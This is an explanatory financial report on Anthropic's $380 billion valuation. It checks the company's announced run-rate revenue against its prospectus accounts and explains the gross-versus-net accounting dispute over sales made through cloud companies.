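# Revenue growth and enterprise adoption behind Anthropic's $380 billion valuation

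## The company, the funding round and the terms used

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, analyse documents and write computer code, and sells access to them mostly to businesses. Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, led the group of former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who founded the company in 2021. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that investors had invested $30 billion at a price that valued the company at $380 billion. It had first earned revenue less than three years earlier, and its sales in 2025 totalled $4.6 billion.

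Investors who paid a price so far above sales were betting on growth. In its announcement, Anthropic supported that price with figures on how fast its revenue was rising and how many businesses were adopting Claude. Eight months later it published accounts that cover the first part of the period the investors were betting on. Comparing the announcement with the accounts takes some care, because Anthropic measured revenue differently in each and because a valuation is harder to interpret than it looks.

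### How Anthropic earns its money

Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by the token. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) defines a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. These customers typically reach Claude through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. Anthropic charges for the tokens the model reads and charges more for the tokens it writes. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, lists late-2026 prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Opus 5.5, a model for complex coding and professional work. The lighter Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much.

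Those tiny prices add up to billions largely because of agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, programs and web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and tries again, and every step sends more tokens through the model. Suppose a job reads 3 million tokens and writes 200,000. At the Opus price it costs $12 plus $4, or $16, before any discount for text the model has already processed. A company that runs a thousand of these jobs a month spends $192,000 a year, and its spending can reach that level without any new users.

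Revenue of this sort can climb very fast, but it can also drop fast because much of it comes without any long-term commitment. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Sacra's figures support this description. At the end of September 2026, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn, less than it had sold in the previous three months.

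Subscriptions bring in the rest. Individuals pay $20 a month for Claude Pro, or $100 or $200 for the Max plans, which have higher limits. Businesses pay $20 to $125 a month per seat. A contract can combine subscription and usage charges. On Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, for example, the customer pays $20 a month per seat, plus API rates for tokens.

In the first nine months of 2026, use-based sales came to $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions came to $6.9 billion, or 21%. The proportion hardly changed over that time. Kahn put use-based sales at $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion in first-half revenue, about 80%, which leaves roughly 78% for the third quarter. This split only roughly matches the one between business and consumer revenue. Kahn describes the use-based money as coming from enterprise customers, but companies also buy subscriptions by the seat, and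 individual programmers can pay by the token, so the true business share could be higher or lower than 79%.

Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. The cloud services let a large company buy Claude from a supplier it already uses. They account for more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, who also point out that the same three companies finance Anthropic and sell it computing power. Because money flows both ways between Anthropic and these companies, it is harder to interpret the revenue figures and to explain who was willing to invest at a $380 billion valuation, and why.

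### The round of February 2026

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, Anthropic's Series G (start-ups letter their funding rounds in order). Anthropic named D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX as co-leaders in its announcement. It also listed thirty other significant investors, including Sequoia Capital, Fidelity, Temasek and funds of BlackRock.

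The February total of $30 billion also included "a portion" of two investments announced earlier, though Anthropic did not say how large a portion. On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia hardware.

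This affects the claim, made in many news reports, that the round tripled in size. In December 2025 Anthropic signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement on the terms of an investment, for $10 billion, including $1.5 billion each from GIC and Coatue, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Closes Funding Round Exceeding Its $10 Billion Target*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) gave the same total on 7 January, citing people familiar with the talks. By late January the reports differed. TechBriefly's *Anthropic doubles funding target to $20B as valuation hits $350B* (2026) cited a Financial Times report of a $20 billion target, while Benzinga cited a CNBC report that the round was closing at $10 billion to $15 billion, with money from Microsoft and Nvidia possibly to follow.

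The original $10 billion target excluded the money promised by Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Claude creator Anthropic reportedly hits $350 billion valuation*. The final $30 billion included some of that money, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Microsoft and Nvidia had promised at most $15 billion between them, so other investors must have supplied at least $15 billion. Demand therefore clearly exceeded the plan, by at least 50%. Whether the comparable part of the round tripled depends on how much came from Microsoft and Nvidia, which has not been disclosed.

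### What the $380 billion figure means

The $380 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning that it counts the new money as part of the company. Bloomberg's January figure was $350 billion "before the new investment" (the pre-money valuation), and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) describes the February figure as including the money raised. The sum is simple:

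$350 billion (pre-money) + $30 billion (new money) = $380 billion (post-money)

The new investors paid $30 billion, and the $380 billion valuation includes that money, so they got 30/380 of the shares, a little under 8%.

The $380 billion valuation is the share price agreed between the investors and the company, multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody paid or offered that amount for the whole company. For Anthropic's next round, in May 2026, Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private company shares, gives a price of $589.01 a share and a valuation of $965 billion, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. Only a small fraction of those were newly sold, and their price set the value of the rest. If the holders of the 92% of shares not newly sold in the February round had all tried to sell at once, they would almost certainly not have got the same price.

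Some of the investors who agreed to the price may have had reasons to accept a high one. Microsoft and Nvidia stood to sell Anthropic a great deal of computing, so a high share price may have cost them less than it seems. GIC and Coatue were already shareholders, and a higher price makes existing holdings look more valuable. GIC (2026) presented the investment as building on its stake from the September 2025 round, in which Coatue had also taken part. However, GIC and Coatue paid the same high price for their new shares, and at least half of the money came from investors other than Microsoft and Nvidia, nearly all of them funds and banks whose return depends on the shares alone. The price therefore looks like a real one, although it was agreed for only a small share of the company.

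Subtracting the $30 billion raised from the $380 billion valuation gives $350 billion, the pre-money figure Bloomberg had reported on 7 January. The round grew but the price did not change, so investors had settled on it by early January at the latest, and perhaps with the December term sheet. Anthropic's annualised sales were then nearer the $9 billion that Sacra gives for the end of 2025 than the $14 billion in the February announcement. Dividing $380 billion by $14 billion therefore compares an older price with newer sales, which makes the deal look cheaper than it did to the people who agreed to it.

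Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, reported that current and former employees could also sell shares that month, at a valuation of $350 billion. If that figure excluded the shares newly issued in the round, employees were getting the same price per share as the investors paid. If it included them, employees were getting about 8% less.

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion in September 2025, when it raised $13 billion. The valuation tripled in those six months, then doubled in the next five to $380 billion. A small part of the increase is new cash, because each post-money figure includes the money just raised. Without the $30 billion raised in February, the valuation rose 91% after September, from $183 billion to $350 billion.

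### What Anthropic claimed, and the later check

Anthropic gave several reasons for the valuation. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in a year, more than 500 were spending over $1 million, and eight of the ten largest American companies on the Fortune list used Claude. Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of the run-rate revenue, over double its level at the start of January, and more than half of that came from enterprise use. One outside estimate found that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Anthropic also cited more than thirty products and features launched in January, including Cowork, an agent for office work, with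 eleven plugins that adapt it to jobs such as sales or law. Its newest model, Opus 4.6, led a test of professional tasks called GDPval-AA. Anthropic also claimed that Claude was the only frontier model sold through all three of the largest cloud services.

GIC published its own statement the same day, but it adds little independent confirmation because its growth and customer figures match Anthropic's in nearly the same words. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* explained that businesses pay more than consumers and that Wall Street was favouring AI companies with a strong hold on business customers, which explains the emphasis on them.

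Outsiders had no accounts against which to check any of this in February, but they got them when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that does so in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and its accounts to potential buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on Form S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as the company confirmed the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

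The amendment is more useful than the first version because its accounts run to the end of September. The first version's accounts stopped at the end of June, so they left out the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Both versions report recognised revenue, which is a firmer measure than a run rate because the company earned it in a past period and recorded it under accounting rules.

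The reliability of Anthropic's financial figures depends on the period they cover. Outside auditors audited the yearly accounts, including those for 2025, but not the accounts for the first nine months of 2026, as Rijo (2026) also notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Those nine months matter most for judging an investment made in February. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

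Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic did not disclose how many tokens it processed, its revenue and cost per token, or its sales by cloud partner. Outsiders can see that use-based revenue rose sharply in 2026, but not how much of the increase came from more tokens and how much from a change in the price per token. Nolan quotes the closest evidence available, Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

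The prospectus can show whether Anthropic achieved the growth that investors paid for. Even if it did, that would not prove that $380 billion was a sensible price given what they knew that winter.

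## Run-rate revenue and the audited accounts

The $14 billion that Anthropic cited in February was its annualized pace of sales, about three times its revenue for all of 2025. The accounts in the prospectus allow a fairly exact check of the company's run rates, which one persistent critic has called imaginary.

### How Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue

Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying its use-based sales for the last 28 days by 13, then adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews attributed this formula to "a person familiar with the matter", in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic later put the same definition in its prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026).

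Multiplying sales from a 28-day period by 13 gives a figure for 364 days, almost exactly a year. A 28-day period is also a steadier sample than a calendar month because it always includes eight weekend days, when businesses presumably use Claude less.

Some invented inputs show how the formula could produce the February figure. Suppose that customers who pay by use spent $850 million over the four weeks before the announcement, and that subscriptions brought in $245 million in a month:

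$850 million × 13 = $11.05 billion

$245 million × 12 = $2.94 billion

Total: $13.99 billion, or about $14 billion

In this example, Anthropic has sold only about $1.1 billion worth of Claude. A one-time increase of $50 million in use during the four weeks would add $650 million to the run rate. Willison also repeated an anonymous story from Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use. If the story is true, that spending added about $6 billion to the run rate while it stayed inside the window.

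Recognised revenue includes only what a company has earned by delivering its service. If a customer pays $50 million in advance for a year's tokens, Anthropic can record only the part that the customer has used so far. A strong month counts once in recognised revenue, whereas run-rate revenue multiplies it to get an annual figure.

Run-rate revenue also differs from annual recurring revenue (ARR), which many software companies report, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In its stricter sense, ARR is the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force. A contract for $1.2 million a year adds $1.2 million to ARR, however little the customer uses the software. Most of Anthropic's run rate comes from use that customers have not promised to repeat. Before the filing, the share-trading firm Augment pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1* that some companies annualise their recent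 revenue and others their recent bookings, meaning newly signed business. Anthropic's definition, which is based on 28 days of use, shows that it annualises revenue.

Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate revenue does not replace revenue under accounting rules and is not a forecast, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). It adds that no outsider has verified the figure, that holidays can move it up or down, and that it can include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Anthropic estimated that those sales made up 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the same share applied to the latest run rate of $81 billion, they would total between $4 billion and $6 billion.

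### The published run rates

Anthropic announced the figures for the end of 2025 and for February, April and May 2026. The others come from press reports, investors' pages and the later filings.

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion |
| July 2025 | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion |
| End of February to early March 2026 | $19 billion |
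| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |

Inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the figure for the end of 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) gives the one for July 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported the July 2026 figure, citing Bloomberg. Ehsan calculated the September figure. The October figure is official. Anthropic left it blank in earlier filings and added it on 10 November, in a second amendment to the prospectus.

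When the run rate passed $30 billion in April, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reported finding no company, in any industry or era, that had grown as fast at that size without buying other companies. Growth that unusual is a reason to want better evidence than the company's own announcements.

### Why the run rate was so far above the past year's revenue

*Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of the filing written with ChatGPT, lists audited revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The last two figures agree with the twelvefold growth in 2025 that *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported from a leaked draft. The run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 was about twice that year's revenue.

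That gap looks suspicious at first, but any fast-growing company would have one. The run rate measures sales at the end of the year, whereas the year's revenue also includes the early months, when sales were much lower. A little mathematics gives the size of gap to expect. Suppose that the pace of sales grows smoothly by a factor of *g* each year, and call today's pace *R*. Half a year ago the pace was *R* divided by the square root of *g*, and a year ago it was *R*/*g*. Adding up the pace over every moment of the past year gives revenue of *R* × (1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing *R* by that revenue leaves:

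run rate ÷ past year's revenue = ln *g* / (1 − 1/*g*)

The ratio is close to 1 for a company that hardly grows and about 1.4 for one that doubles its sales every year. Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold during 2025, and for *g* = 9 the formula gives 2.20 / 0.89, or about 2.5.

The actual ratio was $9 billion to $4.585 billion, or about 2.0, so the run rate was lower than expected from the formula. The 28-day window explains part of the difference. Its midpoint is two weeks in the past, so at ninefold growth the run rate is about 8% below the current pace. This lowers the expected ratio to about 2.3.

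The timing of growth within the year probably explains most of the rest. Cape Fear Advisors puts revenue at $197 million for the last quarter of 2024. Judging by Axios' comparison with the second quarter of 2026, revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was roughly $0.8 billion, so sales had quadrupled in six months. Over the next six months they grew about two and a half times. Because so much of the growth came early, Anthropic sold at close to its year-end pace for more of 2025, which raised the year's revenue relative to the final run rate.

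By 12 February the annual run rate was $14 billion, three times the revenue of 2025. Anthropic had earned that much again by about the end of June, less than five months later. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, and more than half of the first quarter's $4.731 billion must have come after 12 February, because sales were rising throughout.

### Checking the run rates against the quarters

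Quarterly revenue allows a closer check on the run-rate figures. Rijo gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $1.16 billion for the first half of that year. Subtracting both from the 2025 total leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. The 2026 quarters are unaudited.

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the quarter's average annualized pace. The fairest run rate to compare it with is from a 28-day window near the middle of the same quarter.

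| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rate to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion (end of December) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $19 billion (end of February) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | over $47 billion (May) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion (end of July), about $71 billion (end of September) |

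The end-of-December run rate was measured late in the quarter, so it should be higher than the quarter's average. Revenue was then growing by nearly half each quarter. At that rate, an average run rate of $8.2 billion for the quarter implies about $9.4 billion by mid-December, slightly more than Anthropic claimed.

The first quarter of 2026 matters most for the funding round. Revenue that quarter averaged an annual pace of $18.9 billion, well above the announced $14 billion. The announced figure covered the 28 days to about 11 February, so it missed the steep rise that followed. The run rate at the end of February, which covered the four weeks around the middle of the quarter, was $19 billion, almost exactly the quarter's average.

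All the run rates from December to April can also be combined to estimate first-quarter revenue. The estimate is about $4.8 billion if each run rate is dated to the middle of its window and sales grew smoothly between those dates. Anthropic recorded $4.73 billion. The second-quarter comparison is less precise because Anthropic did not give the day in May on which its run rate passed $47 billion, but the two figures are still within a few per cent of each other.

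This is not independent proof, since the run rates and the quarterly accounts come from the same company's books. But Anthropic announced the run rates months before it published the accounts, and it is legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus. The run rate for the end of 2025 also fits the audited total for that year. If Anthropic had invented the February figure, the accounts would probably not match it this closely.

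### Did revenue grow tenfold in each of three years?

The February claim was that run-rate revenue had grown "over 10x annually" in each of the past three years. Recognised revenue grew 9.4 times in 2024 and 11.9 times in 2025, so 2024 falls slightly short on that measure. The accounts contain no third growth figure because Anthropic had no revenue before it launched Claude in early 2023. Growth from almost nothing can also produce a multiple of any size.

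The claim, however, was about the run rate, whose growth is measured between two points in time rather than between two full years, as in the accounts. According to inter.capital, the run rate was about $87 million in January 2024. It grew about 11.5-fold that year, to about $1 billion, but only ninefold in 2025, to about $9 billion, so on this measure 2025 is the year that falls short.

Anthropic could still defend its wording by counting from February to February. If the run rate rose smoothly from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $4 billion in July 2025, it was roughly $1.3 billion in mid-February 2025, and $14 billion is slightly more than ten times that. "About tenfold" would have described both years fairly, whereas whether growth was "over 10x" in each depends on the dates chosen. The first of the three years is of little use to an investor.

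### The dispute over the $5 billion

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, provided evidence against the run rates in a sworn declaration on 9 March 2026. He filed it in the company's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and put the company's revenue at "exceeding $5 billion to date". Days earlier, chief executive Dario Amodei had given a run rate of $19 billion.

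flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed* (2026) set the two numbers side by side as a contradiction. They do not contradict each other, because Rao was adding up past revenue and Amodei was giving an annual pace. A company that had sold almost nothing until recently could truthfully report both.

The newsletter writer Ed Zitron made a better argument in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026). He pointed to reports that Anthropic had earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those figures were incompatible with a total of little more than $5 billion by 9 March unless the company had earned next to nothing before 2026. The monthly revenue implied by run rates published from January 2025 to 3 March 2026 added up to about $6.66 billion, which also exceeded that total. Zitron doubted that a finance chief under oath would understate the size of the business, particularly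 when trying to convince a judge of how much it stood to lose. He concluded that Anthropic had leaked "completely imaginary run rates to the media for years".

Reuters Breakingviews had already reported a simpler explanation in March. A person familiar with the matter said that the $5 billion covered revenue from 2023 to December 2025, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by latinodev. At the time, readers had only an anonymous source's word for this. The accounts now bear it out:

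$41 million + $386 million + $4,585 million = $5,012 million

The total exceeds $5 billion by just $12 million. It would have fallen short without the small sums from 2023 and 2024, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Zitron did have reason to complain about the declaration. "To date" should mean up to March, and by then Anthropic had probably earned about $3 billion more, judging by its run rates and first-quarter revenue, which brings the total nearer to $8 billion. Rao's statement that revenue exceeded $5 billion was literally correct, but it left out more than a third of the money. Perhaps the finance department had finished its books only up to December. Zitron was right that the figures didn't match, but he blamed the wrong one. Even the sum of $6.66 billion is too low, because Anthropic's revenue from January 2025 to 3 March 2026 was about $7.2 billion.

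Zitron's other sum, $5.25 billion for the first quarter of 2026, was too high. He assigned the $14 billion run rate to January, the $19 billion to February and the $30 billion to March. But the February announcement covered sales up to about 11 February, and the April one included the first days of April. Counting those sales in earlier months inflates the quarter's total.

Willison had argued in May that the numbers were probably sound because Anthropic had included them in its funding announcements, and lying to investors would be securities fraud. Some companies have invented revenue despite the risk of prosecution, so the accounts are stronger evidence than his argument. He also predicted that the real figures would come out when Anthropic filed to sell shares, and they did. First-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, close to the leaked figure of $4.8 billion, and second-quarter revenue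 exceeded Anthropic's leaked forecast of $10.9 billion.

Zitron suspected that Anthropic might be recording customers' advance payments as revenue before they had used their tokens. Accounting rules do not allow that, but auditors have yet to examine the 2026 quarters, so the question remains partly open. Real revenue can also look comparatively large, because Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment on many sales it makes through cloud companies.

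In *Exit Liquidity*, published two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Zitron (2026) again accused the company of misleading investors. This time he objected to its huge commitments to buy computing power and its "stretched definition" of profitability, both of which concern the cost of earning the revenue.

### Slower growth in the third quarter

Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, rising 132% and then 144%, but rose 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

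The usual year-on-year comparison almost completely hides the slowdown. Third-quarter revenue was still up more than twelvefold on a year earlier, because most of that growth came before July. At a meeting in October, some investors "expressed disappointment with the slowing sequential growth rate", according to a Reuters report that Cape Fear Advisors quote. In *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok had warned in May against assuming that demand would last, citing early signs that companies were tiring of AI.

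Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to price cuts and discounts would raise revenue growth to about 52%, still far below the spring's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put more weight on the products. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, some objected to the way its Fable model retains data, and OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI over the summer, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. These reasons are plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how much each one mattered.

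The slowdown matters less to the February investors than to forecasts of future revenue, because it came late and at a high level of revenue. Even the disappointing quarter amounted to an annual pace of $67.8 billion, nearly five times the run rate in the announcement. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and at least $193 billion at any of the growth rates it measured from the filing. It published that range before Anthropic disclosed its October run rate of $81 billion, which would nearly match the lower figure even with no further growth.

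The run rate rose about 14% in October, after rising only about 9% in August and September combined. If sales kept growing by 14% a month, they would grow by 48% in a quarter, which is roughly Anthropic's growth rate in the third quarter and about a third of its rate in the second. October therefore looks more like a recovery from a weak late summer than a return to the spring's growth. Anthropic warned in the November filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

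## Sales through cloud companies: gross and net revenue

The revenue in the accounts supports the February run rate, but both figures include the cut that Amazon, Google or Microsoft keeps when a customer buys Claude through its cloud. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these companies, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). Total revenue for that period was $16.3 billion, so they take their cut from roughly $8 billion, and its size makes a large difference to how much Anthropic keeps.

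### Who bills the customer and who keeps the money

A business that already rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can use Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry offer Claude in much the same way. The charge goes on the customer's usual cloud bill. The cloud company collects the money, keeps a percentage as its fee and owes Anthropic the rest.

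Amazon may not always have to pay that debt in cash. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion in interest-free loans. The loans were supposed to turn into shares, but that would have taken Amazon over its 12% ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by holding back payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If those payments include customers' money for Claude, Anthropic would still record the sales as revenue but receive less cash from them.

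Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use and for their own products. In those sales the cloud company is the customer, so there is no middleman's cut to account for. The same is true when a business buys directly from Anthropic.

### A $100 sale counted both ways

Suppose that a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $15. The real percentages vary from partner to partner, so the $15 is only an example. Anthropic could record the sale in either of two ways:

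| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $100 | $85 |
| Cloud company's cut, recorded as a cost | $15 | $0 |
| Left for Anthropic's other costs and profit | $85 | $85 |

Anthropic uses the gross method. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* describes a similar $100 sale, in which Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense. If the cloud company is only arranging a sale by Anthropic, it would normally record just its $15 fee as revenue. If it is the seller, it would normally record $100 of revenue and an $85 cost for buying the service from Anthropic.

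Anthropic's profit is the same under both methods, but its profit margin is lower under the gross method because the same profit is divided by $100 of revenue instead of $85. The choice also affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic counts the partners' cuts as sales and marketing, which companies exclude from that direct cost. If running the model for this customer costs $30, the gross margin is 70% under the gross method ($70 of $100) and about 65% under the net method ($55 of $85). A reader who compares Anthropic's gross margin with that of a company using the net method could therefore overestimate how profitable Anthropic is.

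OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. Citing people familiar with the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend on its models through a cloud partner. So $100 of customer spending can add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only about $20 to OpenAI's.

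### Principal or agent

US accounting rules require a company to record gross revenue if it is the principal in a sale and net revenue if it is an agent. The principal controls the service before it reaches the customer, so it records the full price. An agent arranges for someone else to provide the service and records only its fee. For example, when a hotel sells a $200 room through a booking website, the hotel is usually the principal and records the full $200, while the website records only its commission.

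Control is much harder to identify for text from a model that one company made and another may be running than for a chair that a shop buys and resells. The rules therefore list some signs of control: which company is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, which would lose money on anything it bought but could not sell, and which sets the price. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed by Axios, emphasized who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

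There is some evidence for treating Anthropic as the principal in cloud sales of Claude, and some for treating the cloud company as the principal. Anthropic makes the model, and customers ask for Claude by name. Patience says that Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels. But the cloud company sends the bill and often had the customer first. Journalists tend to describe the cloud companies as the sellers. Fortune (2026) wrote that AWS "sells Claude to its enterprise customers", and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, wrote that Google and Amazon "resell" the models. Those descriptions would fit the cloud company being the principal, but the accounting depends on the contracts.

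OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its sales through Microsoft's cloud, where it treats Microsoft as the main provider. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

Patience calls the two companies' sales "economically similar", which is doubtful if OpenAI really gets only 20 cents of each dollar, because Anthropic seems to keep far more. The split probably reflects who does most of the work, though it does not settle who is the principal. A company that hands over its model and receives a fifth of the price looks more like it is licensing a technology than selling a service.

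### The OpenAI memo and the two $8 billion figures

Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion in April 2026 exceeded OpenAI's roughly $24 billion. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, disputed Anthropic's figure in an internal memo that The Verge obtained. She argued that Anthropic's accounting for its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google inflated the total, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Gizmodo reported that she put the overstatement at about $8 billion, which would leave Anthropic with about $22 billion, slightly less than OpenAI.

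Days before the memo became public, Albergotti had reported the same sum with a different meaning. A person familiar with the numbers said that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its own annualised revenue if it counted gross instead of net.

The two corrections look like this:

Memo: Anthropic's $30 billion − $8 billion = $22 billion, against OpenAI's $24 billion

Albergotti: OpenAI's $24 billion + $8 billion = $32 billion, against Anthropic's $30 billion

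Either way, OpenAI leads by $2 billion. Making both corrections at once would be a mistake, because it would compare Anthropic's net revenue with OpenAI's gross revenue. Partners' money could account for $8 billion at each company, but that would be quite a coincidence. Someone may have applied a figure for OpenAI to Anthropic.

We can test the memo's version against the marketplace share in the prospectus. If half of Anthropic's $30 billion came through cloud companies, they handled $15 billion of sales, and a deduction of $8 billion would mean they kept 53 cents of every dollar. If the share was 40%, they kept 67 cents. Such terms are possible, since OpenAI's own partners apparently keep about 80 cents. This is only a guess, but Dresser may have assumed that Anthropic's deals resembled OpenAI's, or may have included what the cloud companies charge for running the model as well as their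 fee for selling it.

Albergotti's version has a weakness too. If OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar, it leaves out 80, so $8 billion of uncounted revenue implies partner sales of $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI would have been booking about $2 billion. But Microsoft, then its main cloud partner, accounted for only $303 million of OpenAI's revenue in all of 2025, according to figures from OpenAI's leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors set out in July. If that sum included OpenAI's share of sales through Microsoft's cloud, those sales came to at most about $1.5 billion. They would have had to grow more than sixfold by April, while OpenAI's total revenue less than doubled. Albergotti's report said "up to" $8 billion, so the actual figure may be much lower.

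### The later estimate of 6% to 10%

A much smaller correction emerged in the summer, when Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion. A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that switching to the net method would reduce its revenue by about 6% to 10%. Since about half of the revenue came through cloud companies, this implies that they kept roughly 12 to 20 cents of each dollar they handled:

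6% ÷ 0.5 = 12%

10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

This estimate is easier to believe than the memo's because it comes from someone with knowledge of Anthropic's books, while Dresser worked for a rival and was writing to its staff. But it still rests on one anonymous source, who may have wanted to downplay the issue. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing its partners' total share of these sales.

The estimate reduces April's $30 billion by $1.8 billion to $3 billion, leaving at least $27 billion. Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI on net revenue in April. OpenAI would have been ahead on gross revenue only if it had to add more than $6 billion of the disputed $8 billion.

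By the summer, Anthropic led OpenAI whether revenue was counted gross or net. OpenAI's annualised revenue was on track to exceed $40 billion, and Axios calculated that Anthropic would still lead by $19 billion to $21 billion if it switched to net. OpenAI would have needed another $25 billion to catch up by switching to gross, about three times the highest figure Albergotti's source had suggested in April.

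### What the prospectus and the regulator add

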